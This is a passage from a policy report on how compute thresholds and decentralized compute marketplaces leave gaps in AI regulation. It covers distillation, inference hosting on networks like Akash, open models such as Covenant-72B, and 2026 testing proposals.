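Thresholds also miss other sources of ability. A small model can learn by imitating a larger one, and Epoch AI notes that regulators usually count only the small model's own training. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the computation. Tools such as web search and programming software can make a model more capable without further training. These gaps would exist without marketplaces, but they mean a network could produce a worrying model while staying well below a legal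 threshold.

Marketplaces may weaken oversight most directly when customers use them to run published models. Kryś and colleagues point out that not everyone who can download a model's weights can run it at full scale, because serving many users takes specialized chips, usually in large clusters. Cloud companies can close the account of someone who misuses those chips, and Ansari reports that they commonly do. A marketplace that promised never to remove a customer would give up that safeguard. Akash's inference business is still small, though. Ansari also finds that researchers have not yet worked out a full framework for governing inference anywhere.

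The open models that networks train themselves add less risk for now. Covenant-72B was about as capable as models from two or three years earlier, and people can download better models that companies trained in ordinary data centers. Kryś and colleagues think this would change if those companies stopped publishing their weights. Networks could then become one of the few remaining sources of new open models, even if their models stayed well behind the frontier.

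Some of the 2026 proposals would not cover such models. In June Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). A threshold low enough to include the networks' models would also include those of many universities and ordinary businesses, a problem Ansari notes for small models generally. Epoch AI would keep compute as a first filter, because developers can estimate it before training and auditors can check it afterward, but would add direct tests of what models can do. A government can run those tests on an openly published model without the developer's permission. If the results are alarming, it can prepare defenses but cannot withdraw the model from circulation.
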